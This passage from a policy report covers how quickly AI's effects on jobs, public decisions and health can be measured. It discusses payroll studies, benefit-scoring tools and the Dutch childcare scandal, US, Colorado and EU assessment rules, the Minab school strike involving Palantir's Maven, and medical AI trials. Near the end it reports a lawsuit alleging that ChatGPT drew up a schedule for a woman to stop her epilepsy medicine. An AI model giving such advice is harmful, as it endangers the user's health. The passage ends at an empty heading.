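These rules would produce figures sooner than most research does, but employers would still have to judge what counts as an AI-related layoff. Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses* reports experts' warnings that unclear definitions could make the Clarity Act hard to enforce. Layoff figures would also miss most of the effect found so far. A firm that stops recruiting graduates but dismisses nobody has no layoffs to disclose, so a useful rule would have to cover posts that employers decide not to fill.

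### How old a new finding is

The payroll study is unusually fast, which makes it a good test of how far labour research can keep up with new models. Its latest data run to the end of June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, announced the results on 12 August. The timetable for the newest finding, that the gap had widened from 15% to 19%, was as follows:

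| Step | Dates | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data while the gap widens by four points | July 2025 to June 2026 | 11 months |
| Analyse and publish | End of June to 12 August 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Total | July 2025 to August 2026 | About 12.5 months |

In 2026 Anthropic has released a new Claude Opus model about every two months. At that rate, it releases six models in the time it takes researchers to collect the data, detect a change of this size and publish the result.

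The finding describes the combined effect of all the models that employers used over those eleven months. The middle of the period was January 2026, when Opus 4.5 was new. By the time the researchers published, Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The finding may reflect even older models, because a firm can take months to buy a tool, reorganise work and change its recruitment plans.

Suppose that Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, began widening the gap immediately and at the same rate. The gap would grow by another four points by late August 2027, and the results would appear in early October. If employers took six months to react, the results would appear in spring 2028. Even then, economists could not separate the effect of Opus 5.5 from that of its competitors and successors.

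Publishing instantly would save only six weeks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* now updates the payroll results regularly, which removes much of that delay. Researchers still have to wait for employers to act. They could look for a smaller change over a shorter period, but they would be more likely to mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of AI.

### The promised research and the agency that counts jobs

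The American government promised in its Action Plan that the AI Workforce Research Hub would produce recurring analyses of AI's effects on employment. The Department of Labor said in July 2025 that the hub would lead a "sustained federal effort". GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* explains that the hub could matter because forecasts range from modest effects to large disruption within one to five years, and policymakers may otherwise be unprepared.

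The Department of Labor planned to launch its AI workforce hub in January 2026, according to the department's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce*. In March, officials presented the hub as a source of AI literacy tools and hiring guidance and a place to share data, according to GovCIO Media's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*. In April, the department agreed to work with the National Science Foundation on training and on research into AI and labour markets, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOL, NSF Partner on AI-Ready Workforce Initiative*.

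In July 2026, a year after the department promised recurring analysis, the hub's research was still to come, according to *AI Workforce Hub*. The department had gathered partners and produced training materials, but these do not replace that analysis. The PREPARE Act would require the department to set up the hub, so its sponsors evidently do not think an executive promise is enough.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which the plan also asked to study AI, lost 12% of its full-time equivalent staff between 2025 and 2026, going from 2,019 to 1,773. Its 2027 budget request lists its funding as $704 million in 2025 and about $708.5 million in 2026. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calculates that the bureau's funding fell by more than 22% after inflation between 2010 and 2025.

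President Trump dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 over revisions to the jobs figures. The American Statistical Association later found about a third of the bureau's 36 leadership posts vacant, including three of the five in the office that produces employment and unemployment statistics. People may trust the bureau's findings about AI less if they think a president can punish its officials for publishing unwelcome numbers.

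Congress has protected the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) budget from deeper cuts. The administration proposed cutting the bureau's money and staff by about 8% each for 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Budget Calls for BLS Cuts, Raising Data Quality Concerns* (2025). Congress instead approved a small increase. The Friends of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), a group of supporters, thanked lawmakers for it and asked for $754 million in 2027. The administration has since proposed cutting the whole Department of Labor's budget by 26% for 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Doubles Down on Labor Department Budget Cuts for 2027* (2026).

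### Research by companies with a stake in the answer

Because the public research is behind schedule, economists rely heavily on private data. Anthropic chooses what to release from its logs, and it uses Claude to help classify whether the conversations show Claude replacing people or assisting them. Outsiders cannot repeat the classification because the conversations are private.

Evidence that AI mostly helps workers may help Anthropic reassure customers and governments, while evidence that AI can replace workers may help it impress investors. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) contrasts the index's mild findings with Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. A forecast and a study of current use can differ without either being dishonest, but a company that publishes both can cite whichever suits its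 audience.

Publishing the data lets critics test it. The researchers at Stanford and Apollo both used Anthropic's index and reached different conclusions, so using the index does not determine the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with later releases of the index. They again found a link between automation and lower employment among the young, but the results for augmentation were mixed.

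ADP has less at stake in whether AI destroys jobs, but it too controls access to its data. In the 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen thank ADP for the data and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab for funding. The Labor Department's hub would likewise depend on voluntary contributions, some from AI developers, so a company could stop contributing when the results became embarrassing.

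Companies are also helping to decide what governments should measure. On 2 December 2026 a task force organised by Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and the Special Competitive Studies Project published 19 recommendations, covering labour data and support for workers (EconoTimes, *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*, 2026). Better data would be useful whoever proposed collecting it, but researchers need a right of access that does not depend on the goodwill of the companies they study.

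### Money, access and time

More money would make the household survey more precise. Twenty years ago the Bureau of Labor Statistics could detect a change of 0.18 percentage points in unemployment within one month, and now that takes two months. The bureau wants to let people answer online and would first test this alongside the existing survey for about 18 months. The plan would cost about $60 million a year, and the new method would enter the official figures in the third year. The Office of Sen. Kelly (2026) published a smaller request from senators: $20 million to modernise the survey, $10 million to enlarge its sample and $8 million for data on AI.

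These sums are small compared with the estimated $2.59 trillion of AI spending in 2026. At that rate, AI spending reaches the bureau's annual $60 million in about 12 minutes. But more precise measurements alone would not identify AI as the cause. The payroll study already follows millions of people and still cannot separate the effects of AI from those of changes in the market for graduates.

Better data would help more with that problem. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told the Senate hearing that the government should link firms' answers about AI to their hiring and wages. She also wanted employers to add occupations to the wage records they already file. Economists could then compare firms that use AI with similar firms that do not, instead of inferring AI use from job titles.

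Firms that adopt AI may also differ from other firms in other ways, such as growing faster, so records linking AI adoption to employment would not be enough on their own to show how AI affects jobs. Introducing AI in some offices before others would give stronger evidence, especially if employers chose the first offices at random, but competition discourages this staged approach.

Lack of access is therefore the main obstacle to learning whether AI is the cause, and lack of money is the easiest to remove. Even with better access and more money, employers would still take months to change their hiring. Evidence about employment will therefore arrive too late to inform a company's decision to release a particular model, but a government planning training or income support doesn't need to know which model caused the harm. The gap for young workers widened over several generations of models,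 and a finding about that trend can still be useful after those models have been replaced.

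## Assessing AI that makes or shapes decisions about people

A benefits office that buys software to rank claims can study the software's effects much sooner than economists can study AI's effects on employment, because the office knows what the software is for, whom it will affect and where the records are. It can do this through an impact assessment, which documents whom a particular AI system may affect and how. The office can also postpone the launch without losing claimants to a rival. Careful assessment should therefore be easier for the office than for a frontier developer, yet legislators in Colorado and the European Union have dropped or postponed rules that would have required it.

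### Assessing one benefits tool

Suppose a city that pays housing benefit wants to find false claims. It buys a tool that learns from past investigations and gives each new claim a risk score. Caseworkers investigate the claims with the highest scores.

The assessors first write down the tool's purpose, which is to choose claims for a caseworker to examine, not to establish that anyone has cheated. If a manager later proposes automatically stopping payments on claims that score above a certain level, the assessors can use this record to show that the purpose is new and needs a new assessment.

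They then list the people affected and look for groups whose past records could mislead the tool. People with irregular working hours report a different income each month, which can look like concealment. If earlier investigators checked immigrants more often than others, they will have found more mistakes among immigrants, and a tool trained on those investigations will learn to flag immigrants more often too.

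The next step is to measure errors separately for each group. Imagine 10,000 honest claims, 1,000 of them from a minority:

| Claimants | Honest claims | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| Minority | 1,000 | 220 | 22% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

The supplier could truthfully advertise that the tool wrongly flags only 4% of honest claimants, even though honest claimants from the minority are eleven times as likely to be investigated as those from the majority. The minority makes up a tenth of claimants but receives more than half of the wrong flags.

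A quick test could miss this because a sample of 200 honest claims would include only about 20 from the minority. If the tool wrongly flagged four of them, the true rate of wrong flags for this group could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The office needs more minority cases. It also needs to know which claims were honest, and finding out may take months of investigation.

The assessors also plan what happens after the software flags a claimant. Caseworkers need the reasons for the score, the original documents and enough time to read them. Claimants need to know that software selected them, and to be able to appeal to someone other than the caseworker who decided against them. A wrongly flagged family can lose its home if payments stop during the investigation, while continued payments limit the harm to some lost time and worry.

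The office keeps measuring the tool's errors after launch. The supplier may replace the model inside the tool, and the new version can treat some group worse even if it makes fewer errors overall. The office should therefore either stay with one version or repeat the tests before each change. It also names someone with the power to withdraw the tool and sets in advance the error rate at which that person must do so. That person can use this power only if the office can still process claims without the tool.

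### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority skipped several of these steps. In 2013 it began using a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. For part of the time, the score depended partly on whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials did not see why an application had received a high score, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

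The authority also demanded a whole year's benefit back over small mistakes, such as a missing signature. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and many fell deep into debt. Appeals often failed because, until 2019, the highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry.

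Comparing the model's error rates by nationality could have exposed one source of the injustice years earlier. Assessing the model would not have prevented all of the harm, because officials chose many of the families through fraud investigations that did not depend on it, and people, not the model, set the harsh repayment rule. The pressure on the Dutch authority came from politicians and a public angry about benefit fraud rather than from an AI race, so slowing frontier AI development would not remove every reason for haste.

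### Duties for American agencies

The US government has required this kind of work from its own agencies under two presidents. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which instructs agencies to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI but still manage its risks, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025).

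M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI. According to ML Strategies (2025), a consultancy, this category includes AI whose output is the basis for decisions about civil rights, education, housing, insurance, credit, employment, or health and safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment.

According to FairNow, which sells AI compliance software, the assessment must document the system's purpose, data quality, costs and potential impacts, as well as a schedule for reassessment and an independent review. Agencies must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, and offer people a remedy or an appeal. These requirements cover nearly all the steps in the housing benefit example, but a general duty to consider impacts does not guarantee that anyone will calculate the error rate for a particular minority.

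The memorandum gave agencies 365 days to comply, until April 2026, but it allows exceptions. According to the legal news site Mondaq, a pilot may be exempt if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or impede critical operations. Waivers need yearly certification, and the officer can revoke them.

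An exemption for pilots makes sense, since a small trial can reveal errors before a tool is widely used. The waiver for critical operations is more worrying. An agency that has dismissed the staff who processed claims could argue that suspending its new tool would impede critical operations, and someone at the same agency would judge that argument. The memorandum also directs agencies to "accelerate and scale AI adoption", so the same officials are responsible for adopting AI quickly and for doing so cautiously.

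Moving quickly on AI and assessing it carefully can support each other. The Federation of American Scientists argues that risk assessments, public inventories of AI systems and ways to seek redress do much to build trust in government use of AI. If so, an agency that skips them may adopt AI sooner but meet more resistance later.

### Colorado repeals its law before it starts

Colorado tried to extend similar duties to private companies. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the act would also have required annual impact assessments.

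Colorado's 2024 AI act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, so no company ever had to comply with the original. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes the replacement as having broad bipartisan support.

The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reports that critics had attacked Colorado's original AI act since 2024 for its broad scope, its burden on businesses adopting AI and uncertainty about how to comply. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the repeal to wider worries about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the European Union's decision to delay its own. A bipartisan committee of Colorado legislators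 recommended the changes.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies must tell people about such tools, keep records and provide for human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. But the new law drops the 2024 law's annual impact assessments and its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

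Notice and human review help individuals, but they would not reveal the pattern in the housing benefit example. Each of the 220 wrongly flagged people from the minority would learn about only one decision, so none of them could calculate the 22% rate. The attorney general might discover the pattern from company records, but someone would first have to suspect it. Other laws still forbid discrimination in areas such as employment and housing, but anyone who wants to use them would lack the same evidence.

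Supporters of the new law can reply that a narrow duty in force protects people better than a broad one that the state keeps postponing. But a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could also delay the narrow duty, which is due to start on 1 January 2027. The attorney general has until the same day to adopt rules on what companies must disclose, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, so companies may have little time to adapt to them.

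### Europe waits for standards

Under the EU AI Act, many systems that help decide who gets a job, a public benefit or a loan count as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of data, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies that use such systems must also assess their effects on fundamental rights.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay for a stand-alone hiring tool or credit score is therefore 16 months. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, five weeks before companies would have had to comply.

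The stated reason is that the technical standards and support measures that clarify the rules were not ready, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that businesses were concerned about the August date because they lacked standards and guidelines. A company told to make a system suitably accurate can reasonably ask how accurate it must be, and a small company could waste a lot of money by guessing.

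Digital rights groups opposed the postponement because it leaves people without the promised protection while employers and lenders keep adopting AI. The delay could also leave a private hiring tool introduced in 2027 outside the rules for years, because the duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market when they take effect unless the design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, have to comply by 2030. Missing standards do not justify postponing all of the work, since an employer can count how often a tool rejects qualified women and qualified men without a European standard.

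The rewrite also makes bias easier to assess. According to HaystackID, a legal services company, developers may process personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they use safeguards. They need data on ethnicity or disability, for example, to compare error rates across those groups.

### The strike on a school in Minab

M-25-21 excludes national security systems, and the EU AI Act excludes military ones. Armed forces have their own procedures for checking a target, and should use them to answer similar questions: who could be harmed, how reliable the information is, and who can stop the attack.

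On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and attributed the strike to the United States. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though the American commander in the region testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

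The main intelligence error is well documented. American records still listed the building as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force. According to the law and security journal Just Security, a fence had separated the school from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a painted sports field. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that one analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

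The military also used AI heavily that day. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield and proposes which unit and weapons to use against a target (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026).

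How much the AI contributed to the mistake is still disputed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. The base was a fixed target, probably from a list the military had compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

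In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for the first day and that some staff trusted the system too much. Some expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions, although it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

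In a third failure, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed warnings for the sake of "expediency" when the intelligence was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

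All three accounts could be partly true, because analysts can leave a record uncorrected, software can pass it on, and a commander can ignore a warning about it. But the remedies differ. Software that checks for old records would help if staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the records were sound, but more warnings would do little if commanders overrode the ones they had already received. All of these accounts rest largely on anonymous sources, some of whom may want to protect their colleagues or a product, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

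The military also learned from the strike more slowly than it could have. A standard third stage of review, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to Cohen's sources. By then American forces had hit thousands more targets. A US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The military has since made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell civilian from military buildings, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven still cannot correct the official databases.

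### Human review under time pressure

Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision to strike, and no published account suggests otherwise. The more important question is whether that person had a realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

People tend to rely too much on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by having people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them. They also followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old records would have been making the first error, missing a problem because the system didn't alert them.

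Time pressure makes such errors harder to catch. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and Torpey reports that this pace reduced the time for extra confirmation. The regional command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. If people reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strikes, as Albergotti describes, one person working 48 hours without sleep would have had less than three minutes for each of 1,000 targets, and ten people would have had almost half an hour. Other analysts and lawyers also check targets, but nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

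A benefits office can make the same mistake more slowly. Suppose its tool flags 200 dishonest claims along with the 400 honest ones. At an hour each, the 600 reviews would take one caseworker 15 weeks. If these reviews clear 90% of the flagged honest claimants, 40 remain under suspicion. If the office allows only ten minutes per case and reviewers clear just 20%, 320 remain, including 17.6% of all honest claimants from the minority and 1.6% of those from the majority. Review that works equally well for both groups reduces the number of errors, but honest claimants from the minority are still eleven times as likely as those from the majority to remain under suspicion.

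An office can find out whether its reviewers are checking an AI tool's output by secretly adding cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. It should run this test at the speed of normal work, because reviewers who do well with an hour may do badly with ten minutes. Reviewers also need information that did not come from the tool, and permission to disagree with it without explaining every delay to a manager.

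When there is no time for a proper check, the outcome depends on the default. A benefits office can keep paying until someone has read the file. A commander can leave a fixed target off the first day's list until someone has looked at a recent image. Waiting is harder with a moving target or an incoming missile, when delay can also get people killed. But the school in Minab had been separate from the base for about ten years, so the military could have corrected its records long before it was under time pressure.

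Software could do some of this checking, and Palantir's new features have reportedly caught some anomalies. But Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

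## Assessing the effects on health

AI affects health in two main ways. Doctors and nurses use it to read scans and check diagnoses, and people ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT about their symptoms, medicines and feelings of despair. Makers of medical AI usually need a regulator's permission to sell it, and researchers have tested some of it in large trials, but the chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people without such permission or trials.

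### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, the X-ray used to screen women for breast cancer. Two readers find more cancers than one, but many countries are short of radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the first randomised trial of whether AI could take over part of the work.

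A computer randomly assigned each woman's images to standard reading or to reading with an AI program called Transpara, which scored them for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total. The program also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

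The researchers planned a safety check after the first 80,000 women and required AI-supported reading to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women. AI-supported reading found 6.1, compared with 5.1 for standard reading, so they continued to the full 105,934 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers diagnosed between screenings.

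| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the number of healthy women they recalled barely rose. But finding more cancers may not help anyone, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause symptoms. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and tend to be more dangerous.

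The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. It led to 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI-supported reading therefore narrowly met this criterion, but the reduction could be due to chance.

The 76 extra cancers found at screening came with only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening would probably have caught some of the others one round later, and some may have been harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers the benefit genuine, because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Harmless tumours can also be small and contained, so it will remain unclear whether the benefit is genuine until researchers have followed the women through more rounds.

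All the readings took place at one hospital unit, on images from one make of X-ray machine, and 15 of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience. The researchers did not record ethnicity, so, unlike the assessors of the housing benefit tool, they could not compare error rates between ethnic groups.

### Nearly five years for one version

The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the final results appeared 57 months later. Recruitment took 20 months, follow-up took 24, and analysis and publication took about 13. More money might have shortened recruitment and analysis, but not follow-up, because an interval cancer can take two years to appear.

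The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available to hospitals in December 2024, the month the follow-up was due to end. The final results therefore came 13 months after the maker had replaced the version tested.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a model to see how much an update matters. Both versions were run on 117,709 old Norwegian examinations of women whose cancer outcomes were already known. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7.

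The old version gave the top score to 90 of 200 interval cancers, and the new version gave it to 89. But 23 of these cancers moved up to the top score and 24 moved down from it. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader even when the total stays about the same.

Testing a new version on stored images is quick because nobody has to wait for the cancers to appear. However, this cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, such as whether a low score would make them less attentive. The Swedish trial remains a reasonable guide to later versions as long as radiologists use them in the same way and tests like the Norwegian one show that they are at least as accurate.

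### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Researchers got answers much sooner about AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has had three years of training and an internship, rather than a doctor. While the officer types up the visit, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow one if it offers advice, or a red one with a warning. The officer must read a red warning before continuing, but still makes every decision.

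Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025 and published their results in July. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. By their ratings, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it.

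OpenAI funded the study and employed several of its authors. The physicians judged only the officers' written notes, so a tool that prompted fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improved the care. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts again rated the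 diagnoses and treatment plans better in the AI group.

Better decisions may have made little visible difference because most patients recover anyway. The researchers cite an estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Officers also fully followed only about 20% of the 1,000 red warnings that experts reviewed. The experts considered 92% of these warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. In the earlier study, Penda had coached officers to act on the warnings and told them how they ranked against their colleagues, whereas the trial added no such incentives.

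| Study | Patients took part | Results | Months from start | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography trial | April 2021 to December 2022 | January 2026 | 57 | Cancers missed over two years |
| First Penda study | January to April 2025 | July 2025 | 6 | Errors in the records |
| Penda trial | April to July 2025 | June 2026 | 13 | Treatment failure within 14 days |

The quickest study measured patients' health least directly. But not all of the 13-month delay in the Penda trial was necessary, since peer review alone took five and a half months. By the time the journal accepted the paper, OpenAI had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5. Agweyu and colleagues therefore treat their result as a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer models to do better.

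AI Consult can run on any language model. In its "shadow mode", the model checks the notes but the officer does not see its advice. Penda used this mode for its comparison group. Before switching models, a clinic could also use it to test the new model on current patients for a few weeks and have doctors compare its warnings with the old model's.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the FDA before changing it significantly. Since December 2022, the law has let makers get future changes approved along with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, reissued in August 2025, calls for a list of the planned changes, the methods and pass marks for testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If an update is on the list and passes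 the tests, the maker can release it without applying again.

One of its examples is a program that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker may retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. If the retrained program can also predict emergencies before they begin, the maker must apply again before claiming this as a use.

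Fibresolve, for example, helps doctors recognise a lung-scarring disease from chest scans. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Its developers compared the two versions on the same 300 patients (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*). The new version recognised the disease in 44.6% of the patients who had it, up from 41.0% for the old one, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%.

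Like the original, the new version had to recognise more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of the others. The data also had to rule out a fall of more than ten percentage points in either figure. On its own, that margin would be generous for a program that finds 41% of cases, since an update could lose several points and stay within it. Comparing every update with the original version at least prevents small losses from adding up.

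Few makers have used the scheme so far. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan. The scheme could matter more as the number of authorised AI devices grows. That number rose from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

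The scheme works because each device has a narrow purpose. A maker can say in advance how it will improve an alarm, but OpenAI could not list everything people will ask the next version of ChatGPT to do.

### Why chatbots needed no approval

American law defines a medical device by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A company that sells a chatbot for writing, programming and conversation is therefore not selling one, even if many customers tell the chatbot about their depression. Without a limit like this, the FDA would have to approve search engines and diet books. But the limit works poorly for a product that can give detailed advice about a particular person's prescription.

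In a lawsuit filed in October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence, Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. They allege that it drew up a schedule for coming off the medicine that controlled her seizures. No court has yet tested the claim that this contributed to her death, as EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes.

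An approval step makes a company state what its product is for, choose a measure of success and produce evidence before selling it. Developers of general chatbots did not have to do any of this for mental health. Approval does not always require a trial as large as the Swedish one. The FDA, for example, authorised Fibresolve after a study of 300 patients.

Chatbots' effects on health can be tested in controlled trials. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults. After eight weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression, a larger improvement than in a comparison group on a waiting list. But clinicians supervised the conversations, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of general chatbots used without supervision.

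### Evidence on the users of general chatbots

The most informative controlled study of a general chatbot came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in March 2025. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The assignments had small and mixed effects. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less with people.

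However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the study also cannot show how they would have fared without it. Cause and effect are similarly unclear in a survey of 20,847 American adults published in *JAMA Network Open* in January 2026, in which daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression.

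An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. In a companion study of more than three million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI and MIT found that a small group of users accounted for much of the emotional use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

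OpenAI's figures measure how many users are in distress, many of whom would have been in distress anyway. A chatbot may have made some worse and persuaded others to seek help. Only the developers can see enough conversations to count such cases, and they decide what to publish.

### Lawsuits and the rules that followed

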